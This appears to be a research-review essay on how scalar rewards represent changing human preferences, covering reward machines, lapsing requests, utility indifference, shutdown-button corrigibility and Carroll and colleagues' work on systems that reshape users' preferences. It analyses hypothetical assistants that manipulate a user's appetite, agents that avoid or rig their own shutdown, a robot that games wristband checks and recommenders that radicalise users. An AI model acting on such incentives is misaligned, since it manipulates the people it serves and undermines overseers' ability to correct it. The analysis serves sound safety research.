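The dispute doesn't affect the choice between dinners. Let q be the chance, in Ana's view, that she gets pizza on a late evening. Given that she is late, the desirability of pizza is 2 − 2q and that of no pizza is −2q. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first falls from 1 to 0.2 and the second from −1 to −1.8, but the gap stays at 2. Only the zero point has moved, which doesn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because it learns gaps. The zero point would matter if a developer used the figures to score how well an evening had gone. A pizza that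 Ana was sure of would score 0 and one she had given up on would score almost 2, so an assistant could raise its score by keeping her in doubt.

### A week of apples

Some preferences depend on what has already happened. Suppose Ana eats one piece of fruit a day and wants an apple, except that after seven apples in a row she wants an orange. A reward model can represent this preference only if its input includes what she ate on previous days, because two Saturdays can be identical except for that history. If she instead liked apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, the day of the week would be enough.

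No reward based on today's fruit alone can express this. On most days it would have to score an apple above an orange, and after seven apples it would have to do the opposite, but it has only one number for each fruit. Adding up the scores over several days doesn't help. Seven apples followed by an orange and an orange followed by seven apples both come to 7r(apple) + r(orange), although only the first sequence gives Ana the orange when she wants it. (Discounting would separate the totals, but only because it gives earlier rewards more weight.)

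The repair is a counter, k, for the number of apples she has eaten in a row, which stops at seven.

| Counter before eating | Fruit | Reward | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, below 7 | apple | 1 | k + 1 |
| k, below 7 | orange | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | apple | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | orange | 1 | 0 |

Starting from zero, seven apples and then an orange now earn 8, and an orange followed by seven apples earns 7. Computer scientists call this kind of device a reward machine. It consists of a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them as events occur, and a reward for each move. Once the memory is part of the state, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the usual methods for Markov decision processes work again. A reward machine can't represent every condition on the past, because its memory is finite. If Ana wanted to have eaten as many oranges as apples over her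 whole life, no fixed number of memory states would be enough.

Eight memory states suffice here because the person who built the table knew the condition. A learner that didn't know it would have to consider which features of the past matter. With two kinds of fruit, there are 128 possible histories over seven days and more than a billion over thirty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the problem with letting a utility function depend on the whole sequence without restriction. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other explains the record just as well, and is useless for predicting the next purchase. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour reward machines and temporal logics (formal languages with terms such as "until" and "eventually") partly because these have enough structure to be learned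 from behaviour.

A developer might prefer to ask Ana about the condition, but people can be wrong about their future tastes. After three apples, she may sincerely say that she will want an apple next week. A machine built from her answer would then differ from one built from her choices.

### Can a rich enough state absorb any condition?

Scalar rewards, which put everything on a single scale, can represent preferences that depend on context. A developer can make the state a record of everything that has happened so far and give the whole reward at the end. Every complete history then has its own number, so the reward can depend on any condition on recorded events. This answers the part about context in an objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that scalar rewards are too limited to represent human preferences. In their summary, aligning an assistant with such rewards assumes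 that a person's preferences are static, complete and independent of context and of other people.

A preference can also depend on things that never happened. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) considers a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would prefer a fair lottery to simply giving the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility theory cannot represent this preference, because the lottery is worth the average of the two outcomes and an average can't be higher than both. The theory can represent it if "Ann gets it after a lottery" and "Ann gets it without one" are separate outcomes, but the state then has to include what might have happened as well as what did.

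Adding detail to the state, however, does not let a scalar reward represent incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but it may not. A scalar reward gives each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must be equal.

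Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such gaps with CP-nets, which can leave pairs unranked. But as Boutilier and colleagues define CP-nets, an unranked pair means only that several complete rankings fit the person's statements. Ana may have a firm preference between wine at home and beer at work that nobody has asked her about. The network looks the same whether she hasn't said or can't decide, but an assistant should treat the two cases differently, because it can ask her in the first case, while another question may get no answer in the second.

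Incompleteness matters little for a pizza order. The main problem with using a rich state for wants like Ana's is the amount of data it needs. Ten yes/no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, and twenty comparisons in each would require more than 20,000 choices from one person. Many combinations are also rare. If Ana is home one evening in ten and her daughter eats elsewhere one evening in ten, and the two are unrelated, they coincide about three or four times a year. A neural network needs less data because it applies what it has learned from common combinations to rare ones. This assumes that certain differences don't matter, and perhaps nobody has checked that with Ana. A CP-net relies on similar assumptions but makes them visible. A missing arrow means that one thing makes no difference to another, and Ana can read it and object.

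Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, the best known, requires a description of each outcome that covers everything the person cares about, which people can rarely give. The best choice under a less detailed description may not be the best under the full one. Jeffrey's formula avoids this problem because the value of a less detailed description is the average value of the more specific cases it covers, weighted by their probabilities.

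But a reward model that stores such an average also builds in the probabilities used to compute it. Suppose a pizza on a late evening is worth 3 to Ana when there is no food at the office and −2 when there is, and that the office provides food one evening in five. The average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2, the figure used for her so far. If her employer starts serving dinner every night, the correct figure becomes −2, even though her tastes have not changed. A reward model whose only input is whether she works late will still score the pizza at 2.

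## How can a request that lapses when it is no longer wanted be written as a reward?

Suppose Ana orders a pizza for seven o'clock but wants it only if she still feels like it then. On McDaniel and Bradley's theory, losing her appetite would cancel the desire, leaving it neither satisfied nor frustrated. A scalar reward has no such third status, because the developer has to assign a number to every outcome, including those in which Ana no longer wants the pizza.

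### A number for the cancelled case

Let W be the proposition that Ana still wants the pizza at seven. Assume that the assistant learns just before seven whether W is true, that it can cancel the order for free until then, and that an order it doesn't cancel arrives 80% of the time. On a new scale, a wanted pizza is worth 10 and a missing one 0.

| | Pizza arrives | No pizza |
|---|---|---|
| W is true | 10 | 0 |
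| W is false | c − 3 | c |

The 3 represents the nuisance of an unwanted pizza, and c is the score for an evening when Ana no longer wants pizza and none comes.

Once the assistant knows whether W is true, c makes no difference to what it does. If W is true, keeping the order is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and cancelling it is worth 0. If W is false, keeping the order is worth 0.8 × (c − 3) + 0.2 × c = c − 2.4, and cancelling is worth c, which is always more. But the assistant may also be able to influence W, for instance by sending Ana a photograph of a pizza at half past six. If p is the probability that W is true, the expected score is

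8p + c(1 − p) = c + (8 − c)p.

An assistant that could move p from 0 to 1 would gain 8 − c. If c is above 8, it gains by lowering p.

| What the reward encodes | c | Expected score if she still wants it | Expected score if the wish has lapsed | Most the assistant can gain by influencing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and delivered | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8, by keeping the wish alive |
| If wanted, then delivered | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2, by talking her out of it |
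| Indifference | 8 | 8 | 8 | nothing |
| Delivered, wanted or not | none | 8 | 8 | nothing |

The first two rows are the "and" and "if" readings, which failed as accounts of Tom's desire to eat because they gave odd results about whether he got what he wanted. Used as rewards, they give the assistant a reason to influence Ana's appetite. The last row is the unconditional encoding, which scores any delivered pizza 10 and any missing one 0. It gives the assistant no such reason, but the assistant never cancels, so Ana still gets a pizza on 80% of the evenings when she has gone off it. Writing her condition into the reward corrects that mistake but, unless c is exactly 8, creates an incentive to influence her appetite.

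Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example of the c = 0 problem. A robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband, loses 1 for serving someone without, and gets 0 for not serving. Half the guests are under age, and the robot correctly judges this from their looks two times in three. Staff check 1% of guests and fine the robot 1 for a wrong wristband. The robot can expect about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

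A value of 8 is also right for only one success rate. If the pizzeria delivers 95% of the time, the assistant is indifferent only when c = 9.5, and an assistant still using 8 would gain up to 1.5 by keeping Ana hungry. If a snowstorm cut the rate to 50%, it would gain up to 3 by making her stop wanting the pizza.

The value of c can be less exact when influencing Ana brings a larger penalty. Say the photograph raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 but annoys Ana, which carries a penalty of 1 point. Before that penalty, the assistant gains 0.4 × (8 − c), so the photograph is worth sending only if c is below 5.5. A discouraging remark that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1 with the same penalty is worth making only if c is above 10.5. If c is between these values, the assistant has no reason to do either. If the penalty falls to 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 7.75 and 8.25, so an assistant that is better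 at influencing Ana without annoying her needs a more precise c.

Counting a cancelled desire as zero, as *Desires with Presuppositions* suggests a utilitarian would, does not settle c, because the zero could go anywhere on the scale. If we subtract 8 from every score, a cancelled wish is worth 0, a wanted pizza 2 and a missing one −8. McDaniel and Bradley compare such desires with bets. A gambler is indifferent to a bet's being called off only if the bet was fair, and these values meet that condition, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. If Ana would rather have her desire satisfied than cancelled, c must be below 10, but that preference does not narrow c any further.

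Indifference may also be the wrong aim for some desires. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how learning systems acquire desires, contrasts a taste for chocolate ice cream with love for one's children. Its author would happily see the first replaced by a taste for strawberry, but losing the second would be terrible. A low c would fairly describe what a person cares about in the second case.

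### Compensating the assistant for a lapse

The adjustment that produces c = 8 is known in AI safety as utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined people guarding an AI with explosives because they didn't know what it wanted. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, unless it valued being blown up as much as carrying on. His method takes an event X with outcomes 0 and 1 and leaves the utility u unchanged in worlds where X = 0. Where X = 1, it becomes

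v = u − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ and U₀ are the average utilities of worlds that share the same history up to X and in which X then comes out as 1 or 0.

Let X = 1 mean that Ana's wish has lapsed. If the developer starts with c = 0, then U₁ = 0 and U₀ = 8. The value of the cancelled evening rises from 0 to 8, and that of the unwanted pizza from −3 to 5. Starting with c = 10 gives 10 − 10 + 8, which is again 8, so the method works without a well-chosen initial c.

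Armstrong recommended an event like a quantum measurement for X, partly so that its probability would stay fixed. He also warned that if the AI learned that X = 0 was impossible, computing U₀ would mean dividing zero by zero. Ana's appetite is a poor choice for X because the assistant can influence it and may be certain by six o'clock that it has gone.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the same problem in *Corrigibility*, for a system with a shutdown button. The system has one utility function for normal operation and another for when its programmers have pressed the button. Pressing the button corresponds to the lapse of Ana's wish, and shutting down corresponds to cancelling the order. They proved that the system will prefer any given action that makes a press less likely, even if the action loses some utility, when the payoff for shutting down is low enough. When the payoff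 is high enough, the same holds for actions that make a press more likely. The limits of 5.5 and 10.5 are thresholds of this kind.

Some designers would deliberately choose the high side. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend systems that want to be shut down, because one that escaped human control would then switch itself off. They discuss the objection that such a system has a motive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that the problem is not so serious. Whatever its merits for dangerous systems, this design would lead an assistant to try to talk Ana out of dinner.

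In their simplest case, Soares and colleagues set the shutdown payoff equal to the most utility available if nobody presses the button, which for Ana's assistant is 8. Their general version adds a compensation term to the shutdown utility, recalculated for each initial action a:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press; a] − E[shutdown utility | press; a].

If the assistant chooses the pizzeria with the 95% delivery rate, its score for a lapse automatically rises to 9.5, but this adjustment has side effects.

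Suppose a rival pizzeria delivers 81% of the time but doesn't allow cancellations. If Ana still wants pizza, ordering there is worth 8.1. If she doesn't, an unwanted pizza will probably arrive, but f brings the score back to 8.1. The assistant therefore prefers the rival to the original pizzeria, which is worth 8, however unpleasant the unwanted pizza would be. With c fixed at 8 and a 90% chance that Ana still wants pizza, the rival is worth only 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × (8 − 2.43), or about 7.85, so the assistant chooses the original pizzeria, where it can cancel. But a fixed c is right for only one success rate, and adjusting c to every rate removes the assistant's reason to prepare for a lapse.

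Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent with their compensation term will not give up any reward, however small, to make sure that machinery it builds also shuts down when the button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes this to the minus sign in the formula. Anything that makes the shutdown case worse lowers the term being subtracted, so the compensation grows by the same amount.

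Another defect is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down when the news is bad. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press rises from 5 to 10. The compensation for a press rises with it, so the agent builds the arm.

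Ana's assistant could do something similar at five o'clock by setting up a message that puts her off pizza whenever the pizzeria has no driver. If deliveries failed only for lack of a driver and the message always worked, she would go on wanting pizza only on evenings when it was coming. Both the expected score given W and the score for a lapse would rise from 8 to 10. Leaving cancelled evenings out of the assistant's average would avoid the need to choose c, but it creates the same incentive, because the average over the remaining evenings also rises from 8 to 10. Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this defect, but they consider the failure to preserve the shutdown behaviour harder to fix.

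Even a system that is exactly indifferent to being shut down can be swayed by a small incentive to avoid it. In Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a system receives the same utility for shutting down as it would expect for continuing from that point, and it can take a detour to avoid the shutdown button. It stays where people can shut it down if the detour would lower its utility, but it takes the detour for even a trivial benefit. Similarly, a coupon worth 0.1 would be enough for Ana's assistant to send the photograph. Carey considers telling the system to defer to people whenever it is indifferent, but then it would defer every time its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

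*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference does work. Among other things, the system's indifference must leave the person vigilant, and the system must be able to obey later no matter what it did earlier. Ordering from the pizzeria that doesn't allow cancellations violates the second condition.

Instead of adjusting the score, a developer can change the event that it depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if no policy available to the agent changes its probability. One can build such an event from W by asking whether Ana would still have wanted the pizza if the assistant had followed some default policy, such as sending her nothing after five. The photograph can't change the answer to that, so c stops mattering. (Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove that an agent with a constant score for an unriggable event behaves as if the event were impossible.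 The 3-point penalty is therefore still necessary, or the assistant would ignore the possibility of a lapse.)

But this approach also ignores legitimate influence. Suppose the assistant tells Ana at six that the pizzeria has failed a hygiene inspection, and she no longer wants the pizza. Under the default policy she would not have heard the news and would still have wanted the pizza, so the reward favours delivery. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when people are supposed to use the event to control what the agent does.

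### A goal that depends on its reason

A developer could avoid scoring the lapse by giving the assistant a goal together with a rule about when to drop it. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), analysed intentions this way. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal p relative to a reason q if:

1. it has the goal that p become true later, and believes that p is not true now; and
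2. before it gives up this goal, it must come to believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), call an agent "fanatically" committed if it keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. An assistant committed in this way would keep trying to get the pizza to Ana after she was no longer hungry, much as it would under the unconditional encoding.

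For Ana's order, p is that a pizza arrives at seven and q is that she still wants it. If she says at half past six that she no longer wants the pizza, the assistant stops believing q and can drop the goal. The definition only permits this, so the developer has to add a requirement that the assistant do it. Dropping the goal also doesn't cancel an order already placed. To cancel it, the assistant needs another goal, that no unwanted pizza arrive, which serves the same purpose as the 3-point penalty.

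The definition gives the lapse no score, but the assistant may still act as if it had one, depending on how it plans while it still has the goal. Suppose it chooses actions by how likely they make p, and it can predict that it will drop the goal if Ana loses interest. The pizza then has an 80% chance of arriving if W is true and none if W is false. Sending the photograph raises the chance of W from 50% to 90%, and so raises the chance of a pizza from 40% to 72%. The assistant therefore acts exactly as if c were 0. It also has a reason not to open Ana's messages, because the rule depends on what the assistant believes about her appetite.

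A developer could have the assistant plan as though it would never drop the goal. The assistant would then have no reason to send the photograph, but it would choose the pizzeria with the 81% success rate and no cancellations. Like the compensation term, this would make the assistant indifferent to preparing for a lapse. The developer could instead forbid any plan that works by influencing q. The assistant would then need a way to tell such plans apart from ordinary helpfulness, since a message saying dinner is on its way may also keep Ana's appetite up.

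### The request as evidence

In an assistance game, the request is evidence about what the person values, not the goal or the reward itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game as one between a human and a robot that share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a fixed parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

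When Ana orders the pizza, the assistant becomes more confident that a pizza at seven would be valuable to her. If she later says "never mind", the assistant treats that as further evidence and cancels, because it now expects her to value a pizza less than no pizza. It needs no separate rule for lapsed requests, and it can also respond to weaker signs, such as Ana starting to cook.

How well this works depends on how the assistant interprets her behaviour. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that her wish has lapsed, and then hears her go into the kitchen. If it has lapsed, she would certainly go there to cook. If she still wants pizza, she is equally likely to go there for plates or stay on the sofa. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lapse rises to (2 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 40%. With the scores used here, the assistant should cancel only if it is at least about 77% sure of a lapse,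 so it does not cancel the order.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this kind of inference can leave a person unable to correct a robot. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one either at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that people act only to advance the task, and initially gives the right shape a probability below one third, a block at the side can't raise that probability above one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape whichever move the human makes. A robot that assumes the human chooses moves partly to inform it can avoid this problem, because it treats the block at the side as a signal. Ana can correct the robot more easily by saying "cancel it", which she would be unlikely to say if she still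 wanted the pizza.

Plain instructions may not be enough if the assistant's model is wrong. Carey describes a game in which the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the robot takes an action worth −50 to the human, whatever she tells it, so no strategy of hers has a positive expected result. If the robot is hard-coded to obey a shutdown instruction and can't avoid receiving it, one simple strategy gives her an expected 0.9. An assistant whose model didn't allow for Ana's wish to lapse would have a similar fault. It might treat her "never mind" as human error, and a rule to cancel whenever she asks would protect her only if the assistant didn't prevent her from asking.

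Because θ is fixed throughout the game, an appetite that may disappear between five and seven has to be part of the changing state s. θ then has to assign a value to each state for Ana, with and without a pizza. The problem of c returns here, because c is the value of an evening on which she no longer wants pizza and doesn't get one. Repeating the game doesn't remove the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures success by comparing total reward over many rounds with a fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned, and the total has to include the rounds in which a wish lapsed.

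Still, the assistant now has to estimate c as a fact about Ana, instead of the developer choosing it. Representing c need not be very hard. Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400. Getting evidence about c is harder, because Ana's choices between dinners on the same evening don't depend on it.

There is also no reason why the true value should be 8. Suppose it is 5, because Ana enjoys anticipating and eating a pizza more than having no appetite. Since she and the assistant share a reward, both then gain up to 3 if it keeps her hungry. She may still object to an assistant that influences her appetite without asking. To account for that objection, the reward would have to depend on how she came to want the pizza as well as on whether she wants it.

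## When a person's preferences change, which of them should the reward follow?

If Ana loses her appetite and her assistant cancels her pizza, it follows what she wants at seven without going against what she asked for at five. Alice's case is harder because she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. When she then asks for fast food, the assistant can grant that request only by breaking her first instruction.

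Carroll and colleagues also consider an assistant that influences what Alice wants. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she settles into eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

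### A reward for each state of mind

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are still the sets of states and actions. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's behaviour, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a leads from s and θ to s′ and θ′, so the system can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and these functions can score the same step differently.

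A person's reward function in a given cognitive state is defined here as roughly what the best available learning method would produce if developers applied it to the person in that state. The reward function can therefore change without the person's values changing. Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether someone who doesn't want another breakfast because they have just eaten one has a new reward function. In their account, the answer depends on how well the learning method can separate hunger from taste.

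A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over the horizon, the number of steps H the system plans for. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have, and the designer can use it. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous".

### Scoring each moment by the person's current view

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or keeps him one. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views.

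| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

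It may seem fair to let Bob judge each moment as he sees it at the time. This is the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone throughout earns 10H. Influencing him at every step earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing him earns more over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). The first act of influence earns 110 less than leaving him alone, and each later one earns 90 more, which makes up the loss by the third step. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user thinks at that moment.

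A defender of real-time reward could reply that −100 understates how much Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, any score below −800 for the first act would make influencing him the lower-reward choice. But if the later Bob may also adjust his scores, he can raise his 100 to 200, which makes influence the higher-reward choice again. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two Bobs could keep adjusting their scores against each other forever.

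Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person rejects in every state of mind. Suppose someone in their original state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and in their altered state scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer to be left alone by 5 points in both states. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50. Influencing them for nine steps and leaving them alone on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the altered person gives both options higher scores.

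Reward models trained on comparisons are poorly suited to avoiding this error because they learn only the gaps between scores. If people compare only options they face in the same state of mind, a developer could subtract 20 from both of the altered person's scores without changing any predicted choice, but doing so would remove the whole incentive to influence that person.

### Keeping to the original preferences

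A designer could instead score every step by the person's initial cognitive state, θ₀, so changing Bob's mind would not change how steps are scored. If Bob starts with his original views, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers collect his feedback, the best policy is to keep showing him the material. If he returned to his original views by chance, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and note that collecting new feedback may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same material.

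They illustrate both objectives with a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often, and each soup needs three onions but only one plate. Suppose the player at first enjoys only delivering soup. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player takes up onions, which offer more chances for enjoyment. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when handling one would raise the team's score, in case the player comes to enjoy handling them.

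The initial reward can also lead the system to change the preferences it follows. In the "writer's curse", which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Because the initial reward scores every outcome by his original ambition, the highest-scoring policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him writing.

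The later Derek scores each step of this life at −10. After 100 steps his total is −1,000, and it keeps falling for as long as the assistant succeeds. The initial reward never uses his scores, so the policy would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000, and nothing limits how dissatisfied he could become.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several use inaction, a policy under which the system does nothing, as a baseline for how the person would have changed anyway.

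| Objective | Whose view scores step t | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step, θₜ | Turning people into more generous judges can pay, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | The person at the end, θ_H | Earlier objections count for nothing. Influencing Bob pays even with a horizon of one step. |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, θ₀ | It can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable. |
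| Natural shifts reward | Each person they might have been at step t under inaction, weighted by probability | It gives up on helping people to improve on their natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter the course that θ would have taken under inaction | It rules out good influence too. In most of the examples, only inaction is optimal. |
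| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with the system planning for one step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer picks, θ* | The designer has to justify the choice, and the system may still lead the person away from θ*. |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state that the person could reach | The selves often disagree so much that only inaction passes. |

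The usual training of chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward if each word or word fragment counts as a step. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding information. If the whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Both comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, such as that the state reveals the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues expect that without these assumptions, the learned reward would mix the views of different people at different moments. That would amount to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

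ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better by one θ's standard and at least as good by all the others. The rule allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The rule allows no influence in Bob's case, because any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than inaction by his original standard.

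Inaction is less appealing in another example, where an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores them at −100 and 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the original Bob against the conspiracy theorist, but with the energised Diana against the tired one. An objective that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that the descriptions could be called incomplete because they omit whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that designers could collect all such information in practice.

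### Planning further ahead

Real-time reward favoured influencing Bob only from the third step, so a designer might keep that objective and shorten the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons lead to influence in a broad class of cases. They consider a finite, deterministic DR-MDP in which the person starts in state s₀ with cognitive state θ₀. A particular action in some reachable state changes θ₀ to θ₁, and nothing can change it back. Let s′ be the state just after that action, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that never change the person. The long-run average reward is

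r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps, as h → ∞,

for a policy π that starts from s and θ. The theorem says that if there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε, with the maximum over all π₀ in Π₀ and ε > 0,

then for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward changes the person. In other words, if the changed person can have a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The system pays the cost of the change once, but the advantage keeps growing by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost. Bob is strictly outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies, with long-run averages of 100 and 10.

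Short planning horizons also cause problems. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. A system that plans further may not. There also isn't always a single horizon length that separates systems that influence the user from those that don't. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards.

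A designer may also not know how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results. Each choice is greedy, but Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

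### Why adding θ to the state does not settle it

Adding θ to the state and learning a single reward, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), does not let a designer avoid choosing between selves. Carroll and colleagues consider two interpretations of this proposal. In the first, each step is scored by the person's preferences at that step, R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). This is just the real-time reward, so it creates the same incentive to influence Bob, and it arbitrarily ignores θ′, the person's preferences just after the step. In the second, the proposal leaves open how the reward should depend on θ and θ′, so the designer still has to decide.

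The real-time reading also leaves out people's preferences about times when their minds will be different. Someone may object now to a future in which a system has manipulated them and they are happy about it. In that future they won't object, so their present objection never counts in a reward based only on their view at each moment.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward can express any of these answers if the state records the whole history. The designer still has to choose how to score each history.

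### Learning preferences that drift

Some recent work on learning changing preferences assumes that the system should serve whatever the person wants now, and studies how quickly it can learn this. *PREFER* (2026) presents a method for summarising reviews according to what each reader cares about, and tests it on a simulated reader whose interest moves steadily from one aspect to another. The learned preferences lagged behind the reader's because feedback arrives only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random gradually caught up. Another version recovered less well, probably because a system that keeps selecting material on the old interest gets little evidence of the new one.

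*PEARL* (2026) tests a larger change, in which 75% of simulated users reverse their preferences. If r is a user's original score for an option, the reversed score is r_max + r_min − r. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. These users' scores moved gradually to the reversed values over three rounds of training and then stayed there for seven more. All the methods did much worse during the first three rounds. By the tenth, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method, because it had spent more of the early rounds exploring. The test is demanding because the old and new scores are blended during the shift. Halfway through, every option has the same score, (r_max + r_min)/2, so a user's ratings at that point don't show which option they used to like or which they will like next.

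Faster preference drift can improve learning. *BECON* (2026) varied how quickly preferences changed while simulated robots learned to balance several objectives. One robot with two objectives adapted better during use at a drift rate of 0.40 than at lower rates, but a version with five objectives did best at 0.10. Moderate or fast drift may help because it gives the system more evidence about current preferences.

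These results come from simulations in which the experimenters decided how preferences would change. In Bob's case, the system itself causes the change, and an accurate tracker would only show that he now likes conspiracy theories. A better tracker would also detect sooner that Alice wants fast food, but that would not determine whether the assistant should order it.

### Would it help to label the desires?

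All eight objectives apply one rule to every desire a person has, and in six of them, which of the person's views counts depends on when the person holds it, or would have held it. But people want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes, and want other things regardless, so the same rule can be right for one desire and wrong for another.

Suppose Ana wants pizza at five o'clock but no longer wants it by seven. A system that follows her initial reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), will still deliver it at seven. That function doesn't take her later preferences, θ′, as an input, so unless the state s includes her appetite, it can't give different scores to a pizza she will still want and one she won't.

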